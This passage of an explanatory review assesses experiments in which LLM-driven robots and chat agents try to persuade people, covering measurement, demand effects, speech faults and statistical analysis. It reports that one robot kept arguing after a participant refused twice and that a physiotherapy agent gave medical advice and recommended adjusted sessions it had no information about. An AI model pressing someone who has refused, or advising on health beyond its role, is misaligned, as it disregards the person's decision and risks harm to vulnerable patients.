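The 100 francs in the Pepper pilot were imaginary, as were the hours of exercise in the online experiment. A participant who gives up no real money or time may change her answer just to be agreeable, or may pay little attention to the robot's arguments. Hypothetical stakes can therefore make a robot look either more or less persuasive than it is. People also often fail to do what they intend, as Vonschallen and colleagues acknowledge, so a participant who assigns two more hours to flexibility training may not do the extra training.

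Other experiments measure how many hours people say they would volunteer, as Darwesh and colleagues did to compare Pepper with a voice chatbot. Answers in hours can vary more than a yes or no, and most people value their time. But participants don't give up any time when they make the promise. The answers also have no natural upper limit, so one participant who offers 100 hours can distort the average of a small group.

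Researchers can test effort directly by having people do something on the spot. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) let participants raise money for a campaign group by clicking a screen up to 100 times, at three pence per click. They also invited people to sign a real petition, and counted a signature only if the person entered a name and email address on the petition website and submitted the form.

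Donating real money is a stronger test if people can keep what they don't give. In the study by Ghazali's group, participants handed over real coins, but every coin had to go to some charity, so following the robot's advice cost them nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, which they could keep or donate. Akbulut and colleagues offered a similar choice with invented organisations and explained the deception afterwards. This can still measure persuasion, because people only need to believe that the money is at stake.

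Even a real donation is weak evidence that someone's beliefs have changed, and most experiments involve small sums. Giving up £1 of an unexpected bonus is much easier than changing a diet or a pension plan.

Behaviour is harder to measure than attitudes, but a change in attitude may not predict a change in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found no evidence that those that changed attitudes towards a petition more also won more signatures (r = 0.05). A second experiment with eight persuasion strategies gave a similar result (r = 0.18). One possible reason is that attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. A robot that gets a willing patient to start her exercises might have no measurable effect on her attitude to exercise.

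In contrast, the older *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The newer correlations are also very imprecise because they rest on only 15 and 8 data points. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. All eight strategies also raised the signing rate by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. It is too early to dismiss attitude scales as a guide to behaviour, but an experiment about behaviour should still measure behaviour.

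### Doing what the study seems to want

Participants may change an answer because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find, which psychologists call a demand effect. The guess is easy in the allocation task, because a person makes a choice, hears a robot argue against it and then has to choose again. People in a control group without advice don't get this hint, so comparing the groups doesn't remove the effect.

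*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with more than 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the results. But a person sitting alone at a computer may feel less pressure to confirm the hypothesis than one who has just met the researchers and their robot.

Researchers can reduce that pressure by describing the study in broader terms and letting people make their second choice in private. Afterwards they can ask participants what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly changed more. They can also add a group in which the robot recommends an option without giving reasons. These participants could just as easily switch to please the researchers, so if a full argument produces more change, the argument is the more likely cause.

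A person who gives in to a robot because refusing feels rude might do the same at home, where no researcher is watching. This effect of politeness is part of the robot's influence, even if it has nothing to do with the quality of its arguments.

### Days and weeks later

Most experiments measure the outcome within minutes of the conversation, when people still remember the arguments and the robot may still be in the room. Wardle and colleagues criticise this reliance on short-term change because persuasion can also mean a lasting change in what people believe or how they look for information. Within a week, a participant may forget the robot's arguments or hear better ones from a friend.

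*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured people's moral judgments again after 14 to 16 days, when 47 of the 53 participants returned. A two-week follow-up can show that an effect doesn't disappear at once, but not whether it will last for months. Some effects of political chatbots have remained detectable after one month.

A follow-up needs to include the control group too, and researchers have to consider who drops out. If people who disliked the chatbot are less willing to come back, the results from those who remain will overstate how persuasive it was.

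How much it matters that a change lasts depends on the outcome. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor has second thoughts. People have to keep exercising to benefit much, so a robot coach whose influence fades after two days has achieved little.

### Asking people how persuasive the robot was

The easiest measure to collect is perceived persuasiveness, in which people rate how convincing the robot or its message was. These ratings can show whether people found the arguments clear or the delivery off-putting, but not whether they changed their minds. Noels and colleagues point out that people can judge a message very persuasive in principle and still keep their own opinion.

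The answer also depends on how the question is worded. *Can I Influence You?* developed a scale that rates a message's effectiveness, quality and capability separately. In one of its studies, average ratings for five types of message ranged from 2.71 to 3.93 for effectiveness but from 3.76 to 5.45 for quality, so a researcher who asked only about quality would have formed a much more favourable impression of the messages.

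*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of rating among the outcomes measured in LLM experiments, alongside attitude change, intentions and compliance. It used intentions or compliance when available, and ratings only when a study had no other measure. It cautions that ratings may overstate persuasion because people want to give socially acceptable answers or are responding to a hypothetical situation.

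Ratings are somewhat related to actual change. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. In the online allocation experiment, people also moved more resources in scenarios where they had rated Charlie's messages more favourably. But they gave those ratings just before their final allocation, so some may have adjusted the allocation to match their ratings.

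These correlations show that people who rate a message highly tend to be the ones it persuades. But a researcher comparing two robots needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating persuades more people, and the correlations don't show that. An invented example with three people per robot shows how the higher-rated message could fail to persuade more people.

| | Individual ratings | Increase in gift (francs) | Average rating | Average increase |
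|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 10, 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Robot B | 3, 4, 5 | 9, 14, 19 | 4 | 14 |

For each robot, the people who gave higher ratings also increased their gifts more. Across all six people the correlation is 0.54, stronger than in the meta-analysis. Yet robot B raised more money than robot A despite its lower ratings. This could happen if, for example, people disliked B's pushiness but gave in anyway.

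In 151 comparisons between pairs of real messages, the message that people rated as more persuasive was more effective only 58 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

Conversations with LLMs show signs of the same gap. One participant in the Pepper pilot followed the robot's advice in all three tasks, then said it wasn't persuasive at all because it felt "too robot-like". Wei and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot as less persuasive once they knew about the sensors, but their attitudes did not move detectably more or less towards its position. The lower ratings may partly reflect fatigue. Even so, researchers who collected only ratings could have concluded that disclosure protects people from being persuaded, which the attitude measurements did not show.

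## Keeping an improvising robot comparable across participants

An LLM robot says something different to each participant, so the treatment varies between sessions. Even an accurate measure of changed choices therefore doesn't show what changed them.

An experiment can still be valid despite this variation. If researchers randomly assign people either to talk with the robot or to a control group, the difference in outcomes between the groups is a fair estimate of the average effect of such conversations. But this is the effect of what the robot actually said, which may not be what the researchers intended. If they compare two versions of a robot, one may also malfunction more often than the other.

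Comparing individual conversations is riskier, because participants help shape them. In the 2024 Pepper pilot, Vonschallen and colleagues dressed the robot in a jacket and glasses for eight of the 12 participants, and for four of these they also described the outfit in the system prompt. Those four asked the robot 19 follow-up questions, compared with 7 and 6 in the other two groups of four. Each question gave the robot another chance to argue. The researchers think the groups probably asked different numbers of questions because the participants differed, not because the robot behaved differently. If people who ask more questions are also easier to persuade, longer conversations will be associated with larger changes even when the extra arguments have no effect.

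### Faults between the microphone and the reply

A conversation can fail because the microphones miss what a participant says, so the language model never receives it. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* describes a system that, in 2026 trials, missed people who spoke too quietly and others who turned to face a robot as they talked to it. Such people hear fewer relevant arguments, which probably lowers the measured effect. If turning towards the robot causes the problem, a comparison with a loudspeaker will also make the robot's body look less useful than it is.

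The next step is speech recognition. Pepper's system processed 234 spoken inputs in the pilot and got at least one word wrong in 92 of them, or 39 per cent. In about two thirds of these cases participants noticed nothing, because the reply fitted the conversation anyway. An LLM can often work out the intended word from context, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) reports from a word-guessing game for preschool children. In the other third the conversation suffered, for example when Pepper asked again for an allocation that the participant had already given. (The split is approximate, because the paper's counts of 68 unnoticed and 26 disruptive errors add up to 94.)

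A robot that mishears someone and answers an objection they didn't raise will usually be less persuasive, so these errors probably make LLM robots look weaker. They also put generated speech at a disadvantage against a fixed script, which stays the same when the system mishears. Whether this is bias depends on the question. A care home choosing a robot needs to know how persuasive it is with these errors included, but a researcher comparing generated arguments with scripted ones wants to exclude them. Pepper's system also couldn't understand the local dialect, so its results may not generalize well to people who normally speak that dialect.

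The robot paused for about three seconds after a participant spoke. Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen (2026), in *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot*, cite response times of 3.84 to 8.96 seconds for other Pepper systems, although the limit for natural conversation is about one or two seconds. Three of the 12 people in the pilot found the interaction exhausting, mainly because of the waiting, and one of them would have liked to discuss more. Slow replies probably reduce persuasion, since they tire people and leave time for fewer arguments. A scripted robot can start its next line at once, so researchers who compare it with an improvising robot should build the same pause into the script.

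Pepper couldn't listen while it was speaking, so participants couldn't interrupt. The effect is hard to predict. People had to hear each argument to the end, which may have helped the robot persuade them, but anyone with an objection had to wait to raise it and may have become annoyed.

Other faults came from the language model. In two cases it stopped trying to persuade, against its instructions, even though the participant asked for its opinion. Lapses like these pull the average effect towards zero, but two of them can't have mattered much. If the robot had made no argument in 2 of the 36 tasks, a true average effect of 9 francs would have been measured as 8.5.

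In another case, the robot kept arguing after the participant had clearly refused twice. This could have increased compliance, if the participant gave in to end the argument, or reduced it, if the persistence was irritating. The researchers had told the robot in its prompt not to compromise, so it was arguably doing what they had asked.

All three deviations occurred among the four people whose robot's prompt described its outfit. If deviations were equally likely for everyone, all three affected people would come from the same group only about one time in eighteen. This could be chance, but the extra text may have made the model less reliable at following the rest of the prompt. Differences between the groups could then come from these deviations rather than from the robot's information about its clothes.

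The tasks also came in a fixed order, because the LLM couldn't reliably follow a more complex procedure that randomized it. Everyone divided money among charities first, then planned a school timetable, then put together a meal. Two participants said that talking to the robot felt unnatural at first, and agreement with the statement "I trust the robot more after this interaction" rose from 4.17 out of seven after the first task to 5.33 after the last. So if people follow the robot's advice more readily on meals than on charities, the reason may be the topic or that they have got used to the robot.

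### Making the robot more predictable

The easiest precaution is to test the system prompt before the study. Vonschallen and colleagues first tried theirs in simulated conversations, then ran the whole session several times on Pepper, and finally tested it on one person whose data they excluded. Rare faults take many rehearsals to find. If a model stops persuading in one conversation out of 18, researchers have a 56 per cent chance of missing the fault in ten rehearsals, and need 53 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Simulated conversations make that many rehearsals practical, but they don't test how the robot handles mumbling or dialect.

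After the pilot, the group suggested limiting the length of the robot's responses. This would make individual replies more alike, but a participant who asks more questions would still hear more in total. Researchers could also fix the number of replies, though this might end some conversations just as they become interesting.

Another suggestion was to use a second LLM to control the robot's behaviour. It could, for example, check each draft before the robot speaks and reject any that argues for the wrong option. This would lengthen the pause before each reply, and the second model can make mistakes too. A "state-based architecture" avoids some of these problems by using ordinary software to track the stage of the session and give the model only the instructions for that stage. The software could also randomize the order of the tasks.

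Real-time speech models reduce the delay by working directly with audio instead of converting speech to text and back. Vonschallen and colleagues report that a later system for Pepper built on such a model replies in less than a second and allows interruptions. In the framework that Studerus and colleagues describe, people interrupt by tapping the robot's tablet. Pepper can't filter out its own voice, so the software still mutes the microphone while the robot speaks.

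These models can also detect a speaker's tone of voice and adjust their own intonation to the content. In an experiment, this means that the robot's voice varies between participants as well as its words. Researchers also have less control over exact phrasing than in a text-based system, and network conditions can still change the delay from one session to the next.

Direct audio isn't always the better choice for recognition. Studerus and colleagues kept a separate transcription mode because it can work better for dialects such as Swiss German. It also gives the LLM a confidence score indicating when a transcript may be wrong. But if only dialect speakers use this mode, they talk to a different system from everyone else, so researchers need to spread them evenly across the groups.

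### Checking what the robot actually said

However carefully researchers prepare the robot, they still have to check what happened. This requires a system log of the words the model received and an audio recording of what the participant actually said. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends publishing all prompts and responses, plus a record of which external tools the model used and in what order. On a robot, these tools include its gestures.

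In transcript coding, researchers define categories, such as "gives a reason" or "repeats the request after a refusal", and people mark where each one occurs in the transcripts. Comparing how often each category appears in each group provides a manipulation check, a test of whether the experimental conditions differed as intended.

*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) used this method to study trust rather than persuasion. Twenty-nine people solved puzzles with a small robot called Misty II, which ran without a hidden operator. A responsive version offered encouragement and help when it inferred that someone was struggling, while the other version mostly answered questions. In the 24 sessions of the main analysis, the responsive version gave encouragement in 36 per cent of its turns and expressed empathy in 13 per cent, while the other version did neither.

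The versions therefore differed as planned, but the responsive robot also took about a fifth longer to reply, and its sessions lasted about two minutes longer on average. Heron and Lau acknowledge that the extra time and richer dialogue may explain part of the difference in trust.

The coding has to be reliable. In the Pepper pilot, two researchers settled on codes through discussion and didn't calculate how often they agreed. That is reasonable for exploring 12 conversations, but a manipulation check is safer with coders who work independently and don't know which group a transcript comes from. Raw agreement can mislead, because two coders who each mark 80 per cent of messages as containing a reason will agree on 68 per cent by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this.

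Researchers may want to exclude sessions that went wrong. Heron and Lau excluded five in which speech recognition had failed in more than 60 per cent of turns. In the remaining sessions, the responsive robot raised one measure of trust by about 15 points out of 100. Including the failed sessions lowered the estimate to about 7, with a plausible range from −2 to 17. The lower estimate describes the robot as it worked in the study, while the higher one is closer to what a responsive robot could do if it understood people. The higher estimate may be inflated, however, because a robot's manner can affect whether communication breaks down. A persuasion experiment should report both estimates, starting with the one for all participants, and researchers should set the threshold for a failed session before anyone looks at the outcomes.

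### Recording which model spoke

Other laboratories can repeat an experiment only if they know which model produced the speech. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, compare the LLM to a hidden human operator, whose role researchers also have to disclose. They ask for the exact prompts, the model's version number, the dates of use and any random seed. Their sample report also gives the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the output. They warn that a repeat may not produce the same results even with all this information. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues have published a similar checklist for behavioural science.

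Such details matter because studies of LLM robots differ so much. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 of them in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* and found mostly exploratory work with widely varying set-ups, methods and measures.

Companies also withdraw commercial models. The paper on the Pepper pilot names GPT-4 Turbo but gives no dated version. According to a user's post in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, two preview versions of that model went offline in March 2026, and the general name "gpt-4-turbo" was scheduled for shutdown the same year. OpenAI explains in its documentation that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface after shutdown. Nobody can then repeat the experiment with the original model, even if the report is complete. Researchers can avoid this by using a model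 whose weights they can download and keep, although it may not be the most capable one available.

### Fixing the listener's lines instead

Vonschallen and colleagues' physiotherapy study reversed the usual arrangement by scripting the patient and letting the agent improvise, so differences between dialogues had to come from the prompts or from chance.

Each dialogue began with a basic prompt, which told GPT-3.5 that it was entering the patient's room to accompany them to the session. The model could also indicate a facial expression and a speaking speed in brackets. The researchers then added up to six further pieces of information, in three pairs:

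- an expressive personality ("outgoing, vibrant, and enthusiastic") and an assertive one, which states its opinion confidently without being too aggressive
- the patient's age (85) and past profession (administrative assistant)
- the time of day (10 a.m.) and a long description of the benefits of physiotherapy

The pairs correspond to self-, user- and context-knowledge in the group's knowledge-based persuasion model. Six optional pieces allow 64 combinations, of which the researchers chose 14. They generated one dialogue for each, in a fresh chat and at a low temperature to limit chance variation. The agent spoke five times and the patient four. The patient's objections became more serious each time so the researchers could see when the agent would stop pushing.

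One researcher coded 295 passages and a second reviewed the codes. The agent expressed empathy in all 14 dialogues and used the benefits of physiotherapy as an argument in 13. It usually did so without having received the description of these benefits, presumably because the model had learned about them in training.

When the patient reported knee pain, the agent usually suggested that an adjusted session might help. In three dialogues it recommended one strongly, and in three others it offered alternatives instead. In the dialogue with only the basic prompt, which Vonschallen and colleagues print in full in their preprint, the agent asked whether the patient had told the physiotherapist about the pain. None of the prompts included information that an adjusted session was available or safe. The agent also gave medical advice three times, such as using cool packs on the knee.

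In every dialogue, the agent stopped trying to persuade the patient once the patient mentioned having the flu. With the basic prompt, for example, it suggested rescheduling and told the patient to rest. The agent also sometimes gave up too early. In earlier research by the same group, physiotherapists and caregivers had said that a robot should ideally make three attempts, but in four dialogues the agent was already offering alternatives in its third message, although the patient had not mentioned any illness or pain.

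The researchers suggest that knowing the patient's age made the agent more cautious, but the dialogues give mixed support for this. When age was the only addition to the prompt, the agent did not recommend an adjusted session for the sore knee. But in two of the three dialogues with a strong recommendation, the prompt also included the patient's age, along with other information. With one dialogue per prompt, we can't tell how much of this was chance.

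To see how typical the dialogues were, the researchers generated five of them another 100 times and compared the texts using a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to distinctive words. The new GPT-3.5 versions scored between 0.64 and 0.73 against the originals, compared with 0.30 for a prompt that didn't mention physiotherapy. Two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored between 0.56 and 0.69. The wording was therefore fairly stable. But "you should go today" and "you shouldn't go today" share most of their words, so these scores are weak evidence that the agent would respond to knee pain in the same way each time.

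### What 27 observers thought

The researchers then showed the original versions of those five dialogues to 27 people in Switzerland. One dialogue used only the basic prompt, and the other four each added something different to it: the expressive personality, both personalities, age with profession, or time with benefits. The observers rated each of the agent's 25 messages for assertiveness, expressiveness and persuasiveness, producing 675 sets of ratings. They rated persuasiveness by how much they agreed with the statement "If I were in this position, I would have been convinced by the robot."

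The analysis estimated how much each kind of information changed persuasiveness by making the agent seem more assertive or expressive (the indirect effect), and how much it did so in other ways (the direct effect). The figures are standardized, so they are comparable. Asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

| Added to the prompt | Effect on assertiveness | Effect on expressiveness | Indirect effect on persuasiveness | Direct effect on persuasiveness |
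|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.32* | 0.29* | 0.29* | −0.03 |
| Age and profession | 0.14* | 0.12* | 0.12* | −0.06 |
| Time and benefits | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Personality had the largest effect, and most of it came through assertiveness. Rated assertiveness was strongly linked to persuasiveness (0.735), and rated expressiveness weakly (0.175). The indirect effect of 0.29 is the sum of 0.323 × 0.735 = 0.24 through assertiveness and 0.288 × 0.175 = 0.05 through expressiveness. The strong link may partly reflect the questionnaire, because one of the four items for assertiveness was "The message is motivating", which is close to a measure of persuasiveness.

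For age and profession, the negative direct effect cancels about half of the indirect effect, leaving a total effect of only 0.06. The observers didn't know how old the patient was, so a remark about playing with grandchildren may have meant little to them. Age and profession always appeared together, and the analysis treated personality as a single factor, so the results don't isolate what each piece of information contributed.

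The 675 sets of ratings are also less informative than they look, because they all concern the same 25 messages. Recruiting more observers would make the ratings of those messages more precise, but finding out what the prompts do in general would require several dialogues from each prompt.

Ratings like these can't show whether the agent would persuade the person it is talking to. The patient in the dialogues refuses four times no matter what the agent says, so there is no decision to measure. The observers had nothing to give up, and 26 of the 27 described their own experience of physiotherapy as positive, so they could admire firmness that a reluctant patient with a sore knee might resent.

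It isn't clear what some observers were agreeing to. Because of the flu, the agent had stopped recommending physiotherapy by the last message of each dialogue. An observer who said the robot would have been convincing then may have meant that it would have convinced them to stay in bed. To learn whether an assertive prompt gets more patients to physiotherapy, researchers would have to use it with real patients and count how many attend.

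## Results from LLM advisers in the allocation task

Unlike the observers in the physiotherapy study, people in an allocation task make a decision of their own. Vonschallen's group has used the task twice to measure how much an LLM adviser changes people's choices, once in the laboratory with Pepper and once online with Charlie, the chat agent that looks like Pepper.

### Twelve people and a robot

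For the pilot, Vonschallen and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 21 to 50, only one of whom had interacted with a robot before. Each person divided 100 francs among three charities, then 20 school lessons among five subjects, then 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. Participants moved resources in the direction Pepper recommended in 22 of the 36 allocations (61 per cent), and the promoted option gained an average of 32 per cent over its starting amount. Their broader attitudes to the topics showed no sign of change.

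When Pepper named a figure, it typically suggested moving only about a tenth of the total, such as ten francs or one or two lessons. It usually gave a brief reason, such as "the urgency and global impact of health crises", and went into detail only when someone asked. The 61 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a small request with a plausible reason is easy to grant, especially when the money is imaginary.

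One participant followed all three suggestions and then called the robot unpersuasive. She was the only participant with previous experience with robots, and the only one who ruled out using Pepper in real life. In one of her tasks, Pepper stopped trying to persuade her even though she had asked for its opinion. She may have changed her answers because she found the suggestions sensible in themselves, or to be agreeable.

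The researchers also compared the three versions of Pepper, with four people in each group. They had chosen the jacket and glasses to suggest competence.

| Version of Pepper | Suggestions followed | Average increase | Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clothes | 6 of 12 | 46% | 4.67 |
| Jacket and glasses | 7 of 12 | 22% | 4.17 |
| Jacket and glasses, described in prompt | 9 of 12 | 37% | 5.17 |

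Each measure puts the three versions in a different order. The robot without clothes persuaded people least often but moved the most resources. (The averages also don't quite match the overall figure, since three groups of equal size would give 35 per cent rather than 32.)

Vonschallen and colleagues suspect that two outliers raised the average for the robot without clothes. Outliers are likely with percentage increases because some people start with very little. Someone who raises a charity's share from 5 francs to 15 has increased it by 200 per cent, which adds 17 points to the average of a group with 12 attempts. An increase from 30 francs to 40 adds less than 3 points. The robot without clothes could therefore have come first because a couple of people had given the promoted option almost nothing at first.

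The differences in compliance are no more reliable. Even if every attempt had involved a different person, a gap at least as large as 9 out of 12 against 6 out of 12 would occur by chance about 40 per cent of the time. But each person made three decisions, and the participant who found Pepper unpersuasive accounted for three of the nine successes in her group.

Compliance also varied by topic. People followed the robot's advice 6 times out of 12 on charities, 7 times on lessons and 9 times on the meal. Nutrition may suit a robot adviser. Some participants liked that they could apply its suggestions in everyday life, whereas several found its arguments about charities and lessons too generic. But the tasks always came in that order, so practice with the robot could explain the rise just as well. The charity task also had only three options, while the other two had five.

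The online experiment presented its topics, including nutrition, in random order. Neither the topic nor its position significantly affected how much people changed their allocations. This gives little support to either explanation, although people may need less time to get used to a text chat than to a talking robot, and the online participants had a warm-up conversation first.

In interviews after the pilot, all 12 participants said that Pepper would be more persuasive if it knew more about them. Seven wanted it to understand the tasks better, and two wanted it to have a clearer role. These wishes closely match the three kinds of knowledge at the centre of the group's theory.

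### The knowledge-based persuasion model

Vonschallen and colleagues proposed the knowledge-based persuasion model for LLM robots and other generative agents. In this model, an agent's knowledge shapes what it says and how it delivers its message. The user then forms an opinion of the message and of the agent, and these opinions influence whether the user's feelings, beliefs or behaviour change.

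The model divides knowledge into three kinds:

- **Self-knowledge** is information about the agent's own role, personality and abilities.
- **User-knowledge** is information about the person, which the agent may receive beforehand or pick up during the conversation.
- **Context-knowledge** covers everything else about the situation, including facts about the topic. An agent in a nursing home might use its knowledge of upcoming events there to encourage a resident to attend therapy.

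The model adapts the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory of persuasion between people that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Their theory covers what persuaders and their audiences know about each other, the topic and persuasion itself. It leaves out a persuader's knowledge of who and where they are because people can take that for granted, but an LLM needs to get this information from somewhere.

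An LLM gets some of its knowledge from training and some from the prompt or from documents the system retrieves. This may be why adding the time of day and the benefits of treatment to the prompt did little to increase perceived persuasiveness in the physiotherapy study by Vonschallen and colleagues. A prompt should matter more when it contains information the LLM could not have learned in training, such as the contents of an invented fitness plan.

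To test the model, researchers can add a fact to the prompt, check whether the messages change, and measure whether people respond differently. They also need to record the context, which in this model includes the robot's appearance, the difficulty of the task, and the temperature of the room.

The model's weakness is its very broad definition of knowledge. "Be assertive" is an instruction, but under the model an assertive personality counts as something the agent knows about itself. Almost any change to a prompt can then count as a change in knowledge, so the general claim that such changes affect persuasion would be hard to refute. Specific claims are more useful, such as the claim that an agent with information about the user will earn more trust and therefore persuade more. Vonschallen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to identify most of these links by experiment.

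### Testing the model online

In the online experiment, Vonschallen and colleagues gave different versions of Charlie different information. Charlie ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Participants divided resources among three fitness programmes, three nutrition plans or three invented companies.

The baseline agent was given only a description of its role, task and capabilities. An agent with self-knowledge had a prompt that made it outgoing, conscientious, calm and assertive. With user-knowledge, Charlie received the person's questionnaire answers, including their tendency to conform, and transcripts of their earlier conversations. Charlie was instructed to use this information only implicitly, to avoid seeming intrusive. With context-knowledge, Charlie received details of the options in the task.

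Participants could read those details themselves, while the baseline agent was given little more than the options' names. Context-knowledge therefore mainly gave Charlie information that participants already had access to, rather than making Charlie an expert. An adviser with less information about the options than the person being advised may well be less convincing.

In a preliminary study, 51 people received prewritten messages on five topics, and the researchers kept the three topics on which the messages had worked best. This was a reasonable way to compare versions of an agent, but it makes the average score a poor guide to how persuasive the agent would be on other topics.

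A total of 160 people completed the experiment, and the researchers excluded 47 of them under preregistered quality checks:

| Reason for exclusion | People |
|---|---|
| No conversation with the agent, because of server faults or skipping | 27 |
| Participant or agent consistently ignored instructions | 2 |
| Finished in under 20 minutes (the average was 53) | 3 |
| Several signs of careless participation | 15 |

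The rate of exclusion didn't differ significantly between versions of the agent. But the exclusions removed people who never engaged with Charlie, so the overall average describes only people who talked with the agent. If all 27 people in the first row had kept their allocations unchanged and been counted, the average score would have been about 6.8 per cent instead of 8.6. Most of those included were women (81 of 113), and their average age was 28. Some of their conversations were missing, leaving 297 of a possible 339.

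People followed Charlie's advice in 45.8 per cent of those conversations. The average persuasion score of 8.6 per cent is small in practical terms. Someone who had given one of six hours to cardio would add about 26 minutes. Many people changed nothing, so the average was higher among those who followed the advice, at least 19 per cent of the possible increase.

The different versions had fairly similar averages. The last two columns of the table show p-values for the estimated total effect of each kind of knowledge, first in the researchers' main analysis and then in an alternative that left out people's ratings of Charlie's body language.

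| Knowledge added to the prompt | Average persuasion score | p, main analysis | p, without body-language ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 6.4% | – | – |
| Self-knowledge | 10.3% | 0.099 | 0.055 |
| User-knowledge | 11.0% | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| Context-knowledge | 9.3% | 0.046 | 0.054 |

### Did knowledge work through people's opinions?

The researchers used a mediation analysis to test their model's proposed chain of effects. Before making each final allocation, participants rated Charlie on qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, and its messages on qualities such as how convincing they were. Participants whose version of Charlie had user- or context-knowledge rated it more favourably. When someone rated Charlie more favourably in one conversation than in another, they also tended to rate its messages more favourably and to move more resources.

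Multiplying these links gives an estimate of how much persuasion passed through the whole chain. The estimate was statistically significant for user-knowledge (p = 0.048) and context-knowledge (p = 0.038), but not for self-knowledge. The researchers also tested a shorter route, in which knowledge improves people's opinion of the messages without first improving their opinion of Charlie. That route wasn't significant for any kind of knowledge in the main analysis.

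Random assignment supports only the first link, from Charlie's knowledge to people's opinion of it. The researchers couldn't assign people to find a message convincing. Someone who has already decided to do more cardio may rate the argument for cardio highly because of that decision. Ratings and choices would then correlate even if the ratings had no influence.

The estimated effects are also puzzling because they are larger than the differences in average scores. Agents with context-knowledge scored 2.9 points higher on average than the baseline agent, but the estimated total effect of context-knowledge was 9.6 points. For user-knowledge, the difference was 4.6 points and the estimated effect was 8.7. The groups that received several kinds of knowledge may explain part of the discrepancy.

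The way the researchers calculated the total may explain more of the discrepancy. They multiplied differences between people by a relationship measured within each person, from one conversation to the next, which may not hold between people. They then added the result to a "direct" effect that appears to already include the influence of opinions. The direct effects alone were 3.1 points for self-knowledge, 2.8 for user-knowledge and 1.4 for context-knowledge. These are closer than the totals to the differences in the averages, and none was significant in the main analysis.

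Statistical power was also low. After the experiment, the researchers estimated that they had a 58 per cent chance of detecting the effect of user-knowledge through the full chain, and a 40 per cent chance for self-knowledge. Such estimates usually assume that the measured effect is the true one, so they are too high if a small sample has exaggerated it. The non-significant result for self-knowledge is therefore not good evidence that an agent's personality is unimportant. Agents with self-knowledge had a higher average score than those with context-knowledge.

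Some of the conclusions depend on which questionnaire items are included. Five of the nine items about Charlie's messages concerned its body language, which participants saw only in video clips. When the researchers left these items out, the model fitted the data slightly better, but the total effect of context-knowledge was no longer significant. Its p-value rose only from 0.046 to 0.054, so the evidence for this effect was weak with or without those items.

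In the alternative analysis, the direct effects of self-knowledge and user-knowledge also became significant. Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that an assertive personality might influence people without their noticing. A simpler possibility is that the assertive agents asked for a specific allocation more often, which may be enough to get a larger change.

The order of recruitment creates another problem. The researchers first assigned people at random to the baseline agent or to an agent with one kind of knowledge. They assigned later participants to agents with two or three kinds, once the first groups were large enough. Half of the 40 people whose agent had user-knowledge came from this later phase, compared with 2 of the other 73. If later participants were easier to persuade for some other reason, user-knowledge would look more effective than it was. The researchers checked several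 possible confounders, including age, gender and conformity, but don't list the recruitment phase among them.

Even if user-knowledge had a real effect, it could explain only a small part of the variation in scores. About 87 per cent of the variation was between conversations by the same person, and 13 per cent was between people. Each participant met the same version of Charlie throughout, so differences between versions could explain at most part of the 13 per cent. Another reason for caution about user-knowledge comes from much larger chatbot experiments, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalization added less than half a percentage point to persuasion, although they measured political attitudes on a different scale.

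### A larger test of personality

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested personality prompts with 360 people. Each person chatted for three minutes with one of eight GPT-4o agents that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each agent was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then chose how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

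The donations didn't differ significantly among the eight agents (p = 0.07), but this doesn't rule out small effects. Part of the test was also weak, because only 59 per cent of the 193 people in a separate check correctly identified whether an agent was authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter did so when the agent was both optimistic and submissive. People may also have had trouble telling Charlie's prompted personalities apart, because an LLM is often fairly outgoing even without a personality prompt.

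The results on trust don't fit the knowledge-based model well. People who trusted an agent more also gave more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. But people trusted the pessimistic agents less than the optimistic ones and still gave them slightly more. The difference in giving was borderline significant. If it is real, making an adviser more trustworthy won't necessarily make it more persuasive.

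### Invented facts and compliments

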